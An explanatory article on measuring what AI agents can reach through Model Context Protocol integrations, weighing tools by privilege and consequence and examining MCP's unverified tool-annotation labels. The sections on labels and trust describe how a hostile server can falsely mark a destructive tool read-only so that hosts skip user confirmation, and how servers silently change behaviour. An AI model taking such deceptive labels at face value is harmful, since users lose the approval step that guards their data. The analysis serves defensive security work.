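# Measuring what AI agents can reach by the privileges and consequences of their integrations

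## Why does the number of integrations say so little about what agents can do?

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that uses tools to take actions, often over many steps. A tool is one function the agent can call, such as "read file" or "send payment". The dominant open standard for supplying agents with tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. Developers write programs called servers that each offer one or more tools, and any agent that supports MCP can find and call those tools. An integration is a working connection between an agent and an outside service, made through such a server with whatever key or password the service requires.

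People usually describe the spread of MCP in numbers. The project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its software kits in July 2026. These figures measure how much software is in circulation, but they give almost no idea of what an agent could do to somebody's bank balance or database. One proposal is therefore to measure agents' reach by what each integration lets an agent do (its privilege) and what could follow from doing it (its consequence).

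### One request, from the user to the outside service

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether to take an umbrella in San Francisco. The application the user is typing into, such as Claude Desktop, is the host. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host coordinates the model, controls which connections are allowed and handles the user's consent. For each server, the host runs a separate component called a client, which communicates only with that server.

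The worked example in the Model Context Protocol documentation is also a weather lookup. The client sends the server a "tools/list" request, and the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and the inputs it expects. The host merges the lists from all connected servers into one registry for the model. If the model picks the tool "weather_current", it fills in the inputs (San Francisco, imperial units), and the host routes the call through the client to the server. The server gets the weather data and returns text, which the model uses in its answer. Anthropic uses the same umbrella question to point out that an agent might instead answer from general knowledge, or first ask where the user is.

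A credential is a key, password or token that proves to a service what its holder may do. A remote server, which runs on someone else's machine, may require a token from the client before it responds. It may also hold a second credential for the service behind it. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, traces the whole chain: the user, host, clients, servers, authorization servers that issue tokens, and the databases and business software behind them. Tokens often carry scopes, which are named permissions such as "read calendar".

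Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional and defines a procedure only for connections over HTTP, the protocol of the web. According to *MCP-in-SoS* (2026), a framework for scoring the risk of open-source servers, a local server runs with the privileges of the process that hosts it and may have access to local files, environment variables and secrets.

### What adding one to the total leaves out

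An agent calls a payment provider the same way it calls a weather service, using the same message format. A count of integrations adds one for each, even if the payment tool has no spending cap. An agent with ten lookup tools therefore scores ten times as high as an agent whose only integration can empty an account.

The number of integrations doesn't show which tools can change things or whether those changes can be undone. The lookup is a read-only tool, which retrieves information without changing anything in the service it reaches. The payment tool is an action tool, because it changes something outside the agent. Some actions are reversible, meaning that somebody can fully undo their effects, but a transfer of cryptocurrency generally is not.

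General-purpose tools also make the number of integrations a poor measure of what an agent can do, because each one opens a wide environment, such as a web browser or a command line, instead of one fixed operation. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study of public MCP tools from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, treats tools as defining an agent's "action space", the set of actions it can take in the world. Stein gives the example of ChatGPT, which can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, a browser tool with the user's login, or a code-execution tool with the right tokens. One browser integration can therefore replace a great many dedicated ones while adding only one to the count.

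The number of integrations also stays the same when a credential's permissions change. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists email-summarizing tools that can also delete or send mail, and file tools that can read and write a whole home directory when they need only one project folder. Limiting either credential to what the job requires would considerably reduce what the agent can reach.

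Security researchers have run into the same problem. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026), a study of servers that fail to check who is calling them, sorted the vulnerable servers by what a caller could make them do. The ability to run commands on the underlying system appeared in fewer categories of server than other consequences did, but it was particularly severe where it appeared. The study concludes that assessing the risk requires considering the severity of the actions vulnerable servers allow, as well as the number of those servers.

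### Three totals for one ecosystem

Even the count itself is unsettled. Three studies of public MCP servers, all published within about eight months, reported very different totals. Stein found 177,436 tools, the research arm of the AI company Cohere found 696,291 in *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026), and Tang, Chen and Xiao found 1,328,233 in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026).

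| Collection | Places searched | Date | Servers | Tools | Source of the tool list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein | GitHub and the Smithery registry | Snapshots of October 2025 and February 2026 | 19,388 | 177,436 | Project descriptions |
| Cohere | Seven public directories | May 2026 | 123,069 listings | 696,291 | Directory listings |
| Tang and colleagues | 17 marketplaces | Published October 2026 | 124,267 unique projects | 1,328,233 | Source code |

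Much of the gap comes from differences in method. Stein started with 73,338 candidates, removed duplicates and projects with no GitHub stars, used a language model to filter out entries that were not servers, and kept only servers whose descriptions clearly defined their tools. Tang and colleagues started with 414,733 marketplace records and had 124,267 projects left after removing invalid and duplicate entries. They then searched the code itself for the places where a program registers a tool. They covered only the seven most common programming languages, so their tools come from 110,482 of the projects.

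The second and third collections hold almost the same number of servers, but one has nearly twice as many tools as the other. The most likely reason is that source code reveals tools that a directory page leaves out, though the collections also differ in date and probably in which servers they include.

The number of integrations also depends heavily on the date of the count. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, recorded every server in the official MCP registry on 14 July 2026 and again on 22 August. In those 39 days, the registry grew 46%, from 16,548 servers to 24,135.

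Many of the entries also do not work. Afsar drew 400 servers at random from those that run locally as packages for Node.js, a common programming platform, and tried to start each one once, without repairs or credentials. Only 48.8% completed the opening exchange of messages. Another 13.3% needed credentials, and 37.5% failed, though a few might have started on a second attempt. Servers on the open internet also disappear quickly. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) found that 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one July scan were missing three days later. A single publisher can also account for much of a total. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) counted 98,291 tools on remote servers, 45% of them from one publisher.

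Public counts also omit servers that companies use to connect agents to their own internal systems. Companies never publish this software, as both Stein and Cohere acknowledge. These omissions can make a public total too low even as other errors make it too high.

### More tools, the same abilities

Even an exact total would be a poor guide to what agents can do, because many tools do the same thing. Tang and colleagues sorted 953,172 of their tools into 58,915 capabilities. Tools share a capability if they perform the same operation on the same kind of resource, whoever wrote them. For example, eighteen separate tools send an email through Gmail. Of the sorted tools, 98.5% share their capability with at least one other tool, and 74.1% with at least twenty.

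Having more tools also doesn't reliably give agents a wider range of abilities. Mathematics tools cover only 154 capabilities, and the five capabilities with the most tools account for over a third of all mathematics tools, compared with 3.3% for the top five in software development.

The sorting is imperfect. In a random sample of 200 tools, 87% were in the right category, and 85% of the pairs that shared a category were comparable, according to a language model whose judgements closely matched those of two of the researchers. These errors could lower the 98.5% figure somewhat, but they are unlikely to overturn it, because three-quarters of the tools have twenty or more apparent counterparts.

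Afsar's figures do not rule out duplication among tools, even though 0.0% of the 2,756 distinct tools from the servers that started had a near-identical description by a different author. Afsar compared wording, and two developers can describe the same operation in different words. The sample was also small. If a tool had twenty counterparts among a million others, a draw of under three thousand would rarely include even one of them.

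Adding a second Gmail tool raises the number of integrations by one, whether or not it extends the agent's reach. The agent can do nothing new if the tool connects to the same account with the same permissions, but it gains access to a whole additional mailbox if the tool connects to a different person's account.

Counting tools instead of servers, or the reverse, doesn't help much. The working servers in Afsar's sample offered a median of eight tools and a maximum of 300, and developers can split one job across many tools or combine several jobs in one. Cohere found a lot of splitting. When its researchers grouped the tools that did not perform a whole task listed in the standard US database of occupations, 693 of the 1,136 groups were fragments of familiar work.

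### The case for counting, and for the alternative

Counting integrations is easy and repeatable, and it requires no opinion about what is harmful. Afsar's program read the entire official registry without running any of the software listed there, and anyone who applies the same rules to the same snapshot should get the same number. Watching public listings can also give early notice. Stein notes that an unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on GitHub in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI built calendar tools into their own products in April and August 2025.

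The proposal to weigh integrations by privilege and consequence gives up some of that simplicity. Its elements are not new. In January 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its AI centre held a workshop with about 140 experts on how to classify agent tools. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* includes approaches such as sorting tools by the action they enable, by whether they can write as well as read, and by how severe and reversible the possible harm is. The participants did not settle on one scheme, and some favoured combining several.

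NIST also identifies the main difficulty with classifying tools by risk, which is that the risk depends on how people deploy them. A payment tool is harmless when attached to a test account with play money, but not when attached to a company's treasury. A weighted measure therefore requires judgement, as well as facts about each deployment that no public directory contains. A count of integrations is probably fine for tracking how fast developers are adopting MCP, but it is close to useless for working out how much damage a mistaken or hijacked agent could do.

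### Offered, granted and used

A measure of reach could track any of three things, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

The *offered* tools are those a server lists. All three large collections measure these, and Cohere states that its data show supply, not adoption.

What is *granted* is the set of operations that the agent's credentials authorize. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, gives an exact definition. Let M(s) be all the operations that a scope s authorizes, according to the company that runs the service. A grant F is a set of scopes, and the authority it carries is the union of what those scopes allow:

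A(F) = ⋃ M(s), taken over every scope s in F.

A grant of "read calendar" and "send mail" covers every operation that either scope permits, whether or not the agent's task requires it.

What is *used* is the set of calls the agent actually makes.

An agent can usually do through an integration only what the server's tools offer and the user's credential permits. If a calendar server lists a "delete event" tool but the token permits only reading, the call should fail. It is more worrying when the credential permits more than the tools offer. An email summarizer may have no delete tool today but hold a credential that permits deletion. MCP lets a server change its list of tools while an agent is connected, so a new tool could use permission the user granted long before. *MCP-38* describes a related problem in which servers request more scopes as they add features but never give any up when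 they remove features.

The number of integrations also doesn't show how much each one is used. Stein identified 8,469 tools from "official" servers, which are published by registered companies such as PayPal or GitHub. These tools make up less than 5% of the collection, but their servers account for 45 million of 78 million downloads. Downloads are only a rough guide to use, because they record installations rather than calls. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that millions of people a day use the servers in Claude's directory. The directory lists just over 950 servers, fewer than one for every hundred projects that Tang and colleagues found.

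The permissions granted to an agent matter most for judging what it could do, but they are also the hardest part for outsiders to see. Registries publish lists of tools and package sites publish download counts, but only the users, companies and services involved have records of which scopes each token has and for which account.

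## How can tools that only read be told from tools that act?

The simplest way to account for privilege when counting tools is to split the tools that public servers list into read-only tools and action tools. Stein did this for 177,436 public tools and found that action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use over 16 months. That result depends heavily on what counts as an action and what counts as use.

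### The categories

Stein took the categories from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST centre behind the January 2025 workshop on agent tools. NIST published two taxonomies from that workshop in August 2025. One sorts tools by purpose:

| Purpose | Types of tool | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Sensors | Internal databases, diagnostics, internet search |
| Reasoning | Planning, analysis, resource management | Path-finding models, calculators, memory |
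| Action | Authentication, computer use, running code, software extensions, physical extensions, human interaction, agent interaction | Logging in, operating a website, executing a script, using a calendar, moving a robotic arm, phoning someone, calling another agent |

A perception tool is read-only. Most reasoning tools don't change the outside world either. A calculator, for example, only helps the agent work something out.

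The other taxonomy sorts access by permission (read only, constrained write or write) and by whether the environment is trusted. A deep-research agent only reads, but it reads the open internet, which is untrusted. A coding agent in a trusted repository can write freely in a place its owner controls. An agent operating a whole computer can also write freely, but it encounters untrusted material.

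This grid is better suited to measuring reach, because developers can restrict a powerful tool, such as by running code in a sealed-off environment. But public listings don't show how someone has set up a tool. The purpose-based categories require only a description of the tool, so they are practical for a collection of this size.

### How Stein sorted the tools

Stein found 16,956 of the servers in the final collection by searching GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" in their name, description, documentation or tags. Most of the rest came from the Smithery registry. Stein also used two well-known lists of servers to help confirm that the collection included the prominent ones and to identify those from registered companies.

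Stein used the project description from 1 October 2025 for servers created before that month, and the one from 1 February 2026 for newer servers. Each server therefore has a single list of tools, and the data don't include later changes to it.

The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 then classified the tools. It received each tool's name, description and inputs and a summary of the server, and returned the number of one subcategory. The instructions gave "get_database_records" as an example of perception, "calculate_statistics" as an example of reasoning, and "execute_trade" as an example of action. The model worked from what developers had written about their tools, so a misleading description could easily produce a wrong label.

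To check the model's labels, fourteen people with master's or doctoral degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 examples. They agreed with the model's choice between perception, reasoning and action 81% of the time, and Stein reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.7.

Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what luck would produce:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the share of label pairs that match, and Pₑ is the share that would match if people picked labels at random, in proportion to how common each label is. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

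Stein's tools were 50.6% perception, 13.4% reasoning and 36.0% action. Two people labelling tools at random in those proportions would agree about 40% of the time (0.506² + 0.134² + 0.360²). If two raters agreed 81% of the time, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be (0.81 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or about 0.68.

However, the two published figures seem to measure different things. The 81% compares the experts with the model, while Stein describes the kappa of 0.7 as agreement among the experts. The kappa is therefore mainly evidence that people understand the categories in much the same way.

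Disagreement on about one label in five is tolerable for a broad estimate, but the agreement rate doesn't show whether the errors overstate or understate the share of tools that act. The download figures are more sensitive to errors because a few servers dominate them, so mislabelling one popular server's tools could noticeably change the total. On npm, the main package site for JavaScript, 13 servers account for 79.3% of the downloads in the study.

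### From observing to acting

Action tools make up 36.0% of the published tools but 64.8% of downloads over the whole period. Perception tools show the reverse pattern, with 50.6% of tools and 31.7% of downloads. The balance of monthly downloads also changed considerably:

| Share of monthly downloads | November 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Action tools, all servers | 27% | 65% |
| Action tools, servers from registered companies | 21% | 71% |
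| General-purpose tools, all servers | 41% | 50% |

Early growth in tools that act came mainly from tools for particular programs, and to a lesser extent from tools that run code. Later growth came mainly from browser automation and computer control. This shift was sharpest among servers from registered companies, such as Microsoft's Playwright server, which operates a web browser.

In the data, each server has one fixed list of tools, so its share of action tools never changes. The rise from 27% to 65% must therefore come from changes in which servers people download, and it does not show that agents using any particular server became more inclined to act.

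The download data also cover only the 3,854 of 19,388 servers that Stein could match to downloads from npm or PyPI, the equivalent site for Python. Remote servers and the connectors built into chat products are mostly missing. Stein cautions that the figures may largely show what developers are trying out rather than what organizations use routinely.

The starting share is 27% in the paper and in Stein's research summary, but 24% in the blog post where Stein presents the findings, with no explanation for the difference. The blog post also has 95% instead of 94% for the share of general-purpose downloads that involve action, and 46 instead of 47 payment servers in January 2025. Some of its data series end in January 2026, while the paper's continue into February.

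The discrepancy most likely arose because the blog uses an earlier run of the analysis, although both versions report 177,436 tools. It makes little difference to the finding, because the action share more than doubles from either starting point.

### One installation, ten uses

Because downloads record installations rather than calls, Stein has to assume that one installation equals one use of every tool on the server. If server s has D installations, n tools and a action tools, the action share is:

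action share = Σ(D × a) / Σ(D × n), summed over all servers.

If a server has nine read-only tools and one tool that deletes records, a thousand installations count as 9,000 perception uses and 1,000 action uses, an action share of 10%. The true share could be close to zero if people installed the server to look things up, or far higher if they installed it to delete old records.

The assumption also gives more weight to servers with longer lists of tools. Suppose one server has 300 read-only tools, as many as the largest in Afsar's sample, another has a single command-line tool, and each has 1,000 installations. The calculation gives 300,000 perception uses and 1,000 action uses, an action share of 0.3%, even though half the installations gave an agent a command line.

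Another rule labels each server by its most powerful tool. Stein used this rule when checking labels for whole servers. Under it, the server with nine read-only tools and one delete tool is an action server, and all 1,000 installations count as action. By this rule, 11,174 of Stein's servers (58%) can act, although only 36% of the tools can. This rule is better for measuring privilege, because the agent has the delete tool as soon as the server is installed, even if it never calls it.

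### How equal use compares with recorded calls

Records of actual calls show that agents do not use their tools equally. *IdeaTrail* (2026), a collection of runs in which agents developed research ideas, covers seven tools, two of which write or edit files. In these runs, Stein's assumption of equal use would give those two tools 28.6% of calls, about three times the 9.5% they received. Reading and retrieval made up 87.7% of calls.

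Coding agents show a similar imbalance. *SWE-chat* (2026) records nearly two million tool calls from real users' sessions, of which 14.7% were to the read tool and 2.3% to the write tool. Agents can also change files through editing and command-line tools, so the 2.3% does not include every call that changes a file.

The share of an agent's calls that only read depends on the model and changes during a task. In *AutoSpec* (2026), a study of agents writing software with machine-checked proofs, a phase made up mostly of reading accounted for 16% of calls by Claude Opus 5.5 and 53% of calls by GLM 5.3. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) tracked several setups in which reading and exploring began at roughly 60–80% of calls and fell almost to zero by the last quarter of the run.

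Even with a log of calls, someone has to decide what counts as one call. In *RecreationWorld* (2026), a test of agents that combine screen control with coding, GPT-6 Astra used 49.5% of its calls to observe the screen and 23.4% to operate it. But the log counts a command-line call once even if it bundles several operations, while it counts each dedicated screen operation separately. Splitting the bundled calls would probably change these shares.

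These records come from particular tasks, so they cannot provide a correction for the whole ecosystem. They do show that Stein's 65% is a poor estimate of how often agents act. It is better understood as a measure of which abilities people install, weighted by each server's popularity and the length of its tool list.

### Narrow and general-purpose tools

Stein also sorted servers by the kind of environment they give access to. A narrow-purpose server works in a constrained environment, such as GitHub, Slack or a company database, while a general-purpose server offers browser automation, desktop control or unrestricted access to a file system. Stein gave every tool on a server the same label because a server's tools usually work in the same environment.

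Six experts agreed with the model's labels of tools as narrow or general 72% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.3, so this distinction is much less clear than the one between perception and action. Subject to that uncertainty, general-purpose tools made up 14.3% of published tools but 45.4% of downloads. The general-purpose share of servers stayed fairly stable, so the growth in downloads came from people choosing those servers more often.

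In Stein's paper, tools that can act account for 94% of general-purpose downloads. Much of that share results from how the categories are defined, because CAISI counts computer use and running code as action regardless of what an agent does with them. Only a few kinds of general-purpose tool, such as web scrapers, mainly read.

There is also a practical reason, which is that browsers and desktops were designed for people and mix reading with acting. An agent often has to click a button or fill in a search box to find the page it wants, so a browser server that offered only screenshots would be nearly useless. By contrast, 95% of downloads of perception tools were for narrow environments, where a developer can offer one specific lookup and nothing else.

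A fixed label works for "get weather" because every call does roughly the same thing. It fails for a command line, where the same tool can list the files in a folder or delete them. In a browser, the same click function can open a menu or confirm an order.

Two studies of coding agents classify command-line calls very differently. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* places every call under executing and writing, and so treats them all as actions. Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026), in *EPISTEME*, required the models to declare the purpose of each command, and the models declared 3,577 of 3,714 command-line calls (96.3%) to be read-only.

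The 96.3% figure relies on the models' declarations, and the agents had separate tools for editing files, so they had less reason to make changes from the command line. This evidence doesn't justify treating the command line as read-only. The remaining 137 calls went through the same tool, and any of the others could have contained a command that changed something.

Stein acknowledges that a study of tool lists cannot classify what agents do with general-purpose tools. That requires records of individual calls. But a measure of what agents *could* do should count the command line as an action tool, even if nearly every call to it only reads data.

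### Borderline cases

A tool that requests web pages can also act, even though it seems read-only and most of its calls will probably just retrieve a page. If it accepts form data, an agent can use it to post a comment or place an order. Even a plain request can change something, for example if the link cancels a subscription. The request also sends the website whatever the agent put in the address, which could include private information.

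Database tools are similarly hard to classify. Stein's instructions to the model list "database queries" under perception, but many query languages can delete a table as well as read one. The tool's description may say only that it runs queries. Whether it can delete anything then depends on the credential, which was not in the model's input.

Files and memory are also hard to classify. The same instructions list "file operations" under action, yet Stein's paper treats a "read_file" tool as perception. CAISI counts memory as reasoning, which makes sense for an agent's private notes but less sense if the agent stores them in a folder that other people use. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* instead counts updates to an agent's own to-do list as writing, although they may not change anything outside the agent.

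A stricter rule resolves most of these cases by counting a tool as read-only only if, with the credential it uses, no input it accepts can make it change anything outside the agent. A web tool that submits forms fails this test, as does a database tool with permission to delete, but a database tool whose credential only allows reading passes. The drawback is that the rule groups tools that are almost always harmless with tools designed to delete things.

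### Later classifications

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, used a similar rule to identify the most dangerous tools. They call a tool destructive if at least one possible call could permanently erase or replace data, send a message, transfer money or execute any command. By this definition, a command line is always destructive, however an agent uses it.

Their method also uses more detailed evidence than Stein's. Two language models from different companies labelled 366 tools after being given extracts of the source code and access to the rest. The models agreed on whether a tool was destructive 89% of the time, with a kappa of 0.70. That kappa is about the same as Stein's despite the higher agreement, because kappa discounts matches expected by chance, and these are more common when there are only two labels and most tools in the sample are destructive.

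Two people then labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers. They were sure about 56, and their labels matched the models' on 51 of those. In the other five, the models had labelled an action destructive that the people considered reversible or harmless. Asking models what some call to a tool could do may therefore lead them to overstate the harm the tool can cause.

Searching for suspicious words is a much worse shortcut. Yao and colleagues first used a program that flagged tools by their verbs, descriptions, safety labels and confirmation steps. It missed 83% of the destructive tools in 40 projects whose tools they listed in full. Servers' own labels are another possible shortcut. Trofimov and Novikov found a read-only label on at least 52.8% of the remote tools they counted, though a large part of those labeled tools came from one publisher.

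Cohere used a much stricter test for a different purpose. Its researchers asked a language model whether each tool could carry out a whole task from the US occupational database, rather than just inform the person doing the task or handle one step of it. Only 2.6% of the tools in its collection passed.

This does not contradict Stein's 36%. A tool that deletes a customer record is an action tool, but it fails Cohere's test if deletion is only one step in a larger task. More than a thousand tools passed because they matched a single task, using software to generate new images, and that need not change anything in an outside service. Cohere's test is useful for studying automation, but it would be a bad way to find tools that can do damage.

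Other researchers have divided the action category more finely. *AnyAct* (2026), a study of agents that operate desktop programs, sorts tools into seven types: read, write, create, transform, control, export and configuration. Its catalogue includes 20 read tools and 42 write tools. The extra types separate operations with different effects. For example, an export tool normally produces a new file and leaves the original intact, while a write tool may overwrite it. Stein also recommends using more than three categories now that most downloads involve action, and suggests distinguishing actions by how long their effects last, how much they change and whether anyone can reverse them.

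## What do servers declare about their tools, and can the labels be trusted?

Stein used a language model to infer from descriptions which tools act, but many servers also provide this information directly. Since March 2025, MCP has let developers attach four yes-or-no labels to each tool, which the protocol's documents call annotations or hints. An index of agents' reach could easily add up these labels, because any program can read them, but developers don't have to fill them in and nobody checks them.

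### The four labels and their defaults

The *Class ToolAnnotations* reference page for one of Model Context Protocol's official software kits defines each label and the value a host should assume if that label is missing. The examples of how a host might respond come from a March 2026 post by the maintainers on the protocol's blog.

| Label | Meaning when true | Assumed if missing | Possible response by the host when true |
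|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes no data in any system | False | Skip the confirmation |
| destructiveHint | The tool can make destructive changes, not just additions | True | Show a warning first |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with an open-ended set of outside parties, as a web search does | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

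The labels "destructive" and "idempotent" are easy to confuse. In an example from the web framework Nuxt, a delete tool is both, because deleting a record twice leaves the same result as deleting it once. A create tool is neither, because each call adds a new record and destroys nothing. The idempotent label is useful when a connection drops and the agent can't tell whether its call went through.

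A tool with no labels gets the riskiest value on all four. The host should presume that the tool can change things, that the changes may be destructive, that repeating a call is unsafe and that the tool reaches outside parties. These presumptions are the same for an unlabelled weather lookup as for an unlabelled command line. A developer who fills in a label can therefore only confirm the presumption or make the tool look safer. Nearly all the information in the labels is reassurance, and a dishonest developer would want to fake it.

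Few hosts act on the presumption. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but doesn't require it. Yao and colleagues traced the default behaviour of 41 open-source hosts and agent-building kits in their source code, and 32 had no approval step. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, skips its usual prompt for tools labelled read-only. Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, skips it for tools labelled read-only and not destructive, or non-destructive and limited to a closed environment. In 39 of the 41, a destructive label made no difference, because the software either prompted for approval regardless of the label or never prompted.

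Some hosts make the opposite error. In *MCP Annotations Being Ignored*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users complained that ChatGPT asked them to confirm every call to tools they had labelled read-only. The evidence is anecdotal, and unnecessary confirmations are the safer error, but they give developers little reason to label their tools.

### A census of the official registry

Trofimov and Novikov measured how developers use the labels. Their snapshot of the official MCP registry, taken on 27 July 2026, contained 18,688 distinct servers. They excluded 9,454 that had no remote address, because listing those servers' tools would have meant running their software. They requested tool lists from the other 9,234 without logging in or calling any tools. Of these servers, 4,838 returned at least one tool, and nearly all the rest failed to connect.

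The 98,291 tools come from about a quarter of the registry's servers. The census may also have missed tools on the servers that did respond, because the specification lets a server list only the tools that the caller's scopes permit. Any hidden tools probably include many action tools, since operators have more reason to restrict a payment tool than a public lookup.

The publisher behind 45% of these tools, pipeworx-io, accounts for 1,274 of the responding servers. Every one of its tools has all four labels, so removing it changes the results considerably:

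| Share of tools | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one label | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four labels | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| Read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world | 39.9% | 7.3% |
| A destructive label that applies | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Declared destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The 52.8% is the better guide to what developers generally do, though other samples give lower figures. Of the 2,766 tools that Afsar obtained from locally run servers, 41.2% had labels. Developers of those servers treated labelling as all or nothing, with 72 servers labelling every tool and 122 labelling none. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found labels on only 325 of 1,856 tools (17.5%). These studies cover different servers, so the differences between their figures don't show a trend.

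Even the MCP project was slow to label its own tools. Before May 2026, only one of the 18 tools in its example server, which developers use as a reference, had labels. That month, the project accepted *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message* (olaservo, 2026), which labeled the other 17.

Developers set the destructive label on 65.8% of all tools, in most cases to "false". The label is meaningful only for tools that can change things, and 52.8% of all tools have it alongside a label marking them as read-only. (This figure matches the 52.8% in the table by coincidence.) Excluding these read-only tools leaves the 12.9% of all tools whose destructive label applies, allowing for rounding. About a quarter of those, or 3.1% of all tools, are declared destructive.

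Developers make some distinctions between their tools. Among servers with several tools and at least one label, 76.7% use more than one combination of labels. The distinctions are coarse, though, since a single combination covers 79.4% of the tools on the typical labelled server.

### The dispute over trust

The debate over whether unverified labels are useful began before MCP adopted them. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the review how a host could use such a label "knowing that it's not trustable". Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that hosts should ignore every label from an untrusted server, even the tool's display title.

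As a compromise, the specification makes every label a hint, which hosts must treat as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. The maintainers accept the main objection, that a server labeled read-only can still delete the user's files. They argue that hints are useful because many servers are not hostile. For example, a company that runs its own servers can reasonably act on labels its own staff wrote.

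They also reply that a policy can combine labels with other evidence. A company might require approval for destructive tools, or block open-world tools once an agent has read private data. Such a policy can work even if some labels are false, as long as it checks them against other signals. A read-only label, for example, is much easier to believe when the tool's token permits only reading. But then the token prevents the damage, and the label adds little beyond convenience.

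The objection is strongest when a host uses a label to skip a confirmation, because a hostile developer would choose that label. It matters much less when a label makes the host more careful, since a false "destructive" label only adds an unnecessary prompt. The maintainers don't really dispute this, and when someone needs a guarantee, they recommend network controls or sandboxing, which confines a program to a sealed-off environment.

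There is no settled way for a host to decide which servers to trust. According to the maintainers, most hosts take installing a server as a sign that the user trusts it, and make no further distinctions. On these hosts, a user who installs an unfamiliar server from the internet effectively vouches for all its labels, probably without having seen them.

### Comparing the labels with the code

Developers can also mislabel tools by mistake. Yao and colleagues came closest to checking the labels against source code. They had already identified destructive tools from the tools' code, and they calculated what would happen if every host required approval for any tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive.

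Under that rule, in 5.4% of the pairings between a host and a destructive tool, the tool would still run without approval, with the developer having labelled it safe and the server having no effective confirmation step of its own. This figure covers only tools that the study's search program had flagged as possibly destructive. Adding the destructive tools it missed raises the figure to at least 10.6%.

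Some of these labels may reflect a different definition of "destructive". Yao and colleagues count sending a message or moving money as destructive, whereas MCP contrasts destructive changes with additive ones. A developer could reasonably argue that sending an email adds a message and destroys nothing. StackOne, which sells integrations for agents, generates its labels with a rule that marks a tool as destructive only if it deletes something. Under such a rule, a payment tool would not count as destructive, even if the money could never be recovered.

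By the same calculation, if the 25 end-user applications among the hosts followed the defaults, their users would have to approve 82.6% of pairings with flagged tools that turned out not to be destructive, up from 32.5%. People who see that many needless prompts may well stop reading them, but the study did not measure whether they do.

More research compares code with tools' written descriptions than with their labels. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, examined 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. They define an inconsistency as:

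(F claimed ≠ F actual) or (E actual ⊄ E claimed)

F is what the tool does, and E is the set of effects it has on its surroundings. A description fails if it gets the function wrong or omits an effect. A language model applied this definition by checking whether each description matched the code, then checking for a conflict between them. A further query resolved any disagreement between the two answers.

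By this test, 9.93% of the tools had inconsistent descriptions. One example in the paper is a weather lookup that also saves the city to the user's history and updates their profile, so a read-only label on it would be false. But most of the inconsistencies concerned what the tool does, and overclaiming, where the description includes something the code cannot do, was especially common. Overclaiming wastes a call but doesn't hide a change, so the share of tools with undisclosed changes must be well below 9.93%. An earlier study, *Don’t believe everything you read* (2026), also stresses that these mismatches can mislead an agent even when the developer means no harm.

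An accurate label can also become wrong later. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a security census of MCP servers, reports that the registry keeps no version history for tool definitions, so nobody can detect a change in a tool's behaviour from registry data. Among servers with more than one registered version, 40.6% had changed their meaning or destination while keeping the same identifier.

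### What an index of labels would get wrong

The biggest problem for an index would be the tools with no labels, because its result would depend mostly on how it treated them. If it counted only tools declared destructive, it would report 3.1% of the census. If it followed the specification and also presumed that the 26.0% of tools without labels were destructive, it would report at least 29.1%. The result would also depend, to a lesser extent, on whether the index included the largest publisher. Without that publisher, the same two rules give 3.2% and at least 50.4%.

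Source code gives a rough estimate of how many tools are destructive. Yao and colleagues listed every tool in 40 projects from the registry and judged 319 of 1,519 (21%) to be destructive. Their sample is small, covers different servers from the census and uses the broader definition of "destructive". Even so, 3.1% is almost certainly far too low, and assuming that every unlabelled tool is destructive probably gives too high an estimate.

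Even with better coverage, a tool that deletes one draft email would have the same label as a tool that deletes a company's customer database. Like Stein's categories, the labels also don't distinguish one command-line call from another or reflect what the credential permits. If people began to use the index to judge servers, developers would have a new reason to label their tools as safe.

If a developer labels a tool as destructive, an index could still treat that as a reason to examine the server more closely, because developers gain little by exaggerating the danger of their own tools. The index should treat missing labels as unknown and report them separately.

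### Proposals for new labels

By March 2026, developers had filed five proposals for new labels or closely related features. The most prominent, from GitHub and OpenAI, covers trust and data sensitivity. Another would add a broader set of labels for governance and user interfaces. The other three would each add one hint, named "unsafeOutputHint", "secretHint" and "trustedHint".

The maintainers have been reluctant to add labels unless a host would use them. One maintainer, Jonathan Hefner, commented on an early draft of the governance proposal that it was unclear "how a client would behave differently". The maintainers also favour labels that help a host judge tools in combination, because a tool's risk depends partly on what else the agent can use.

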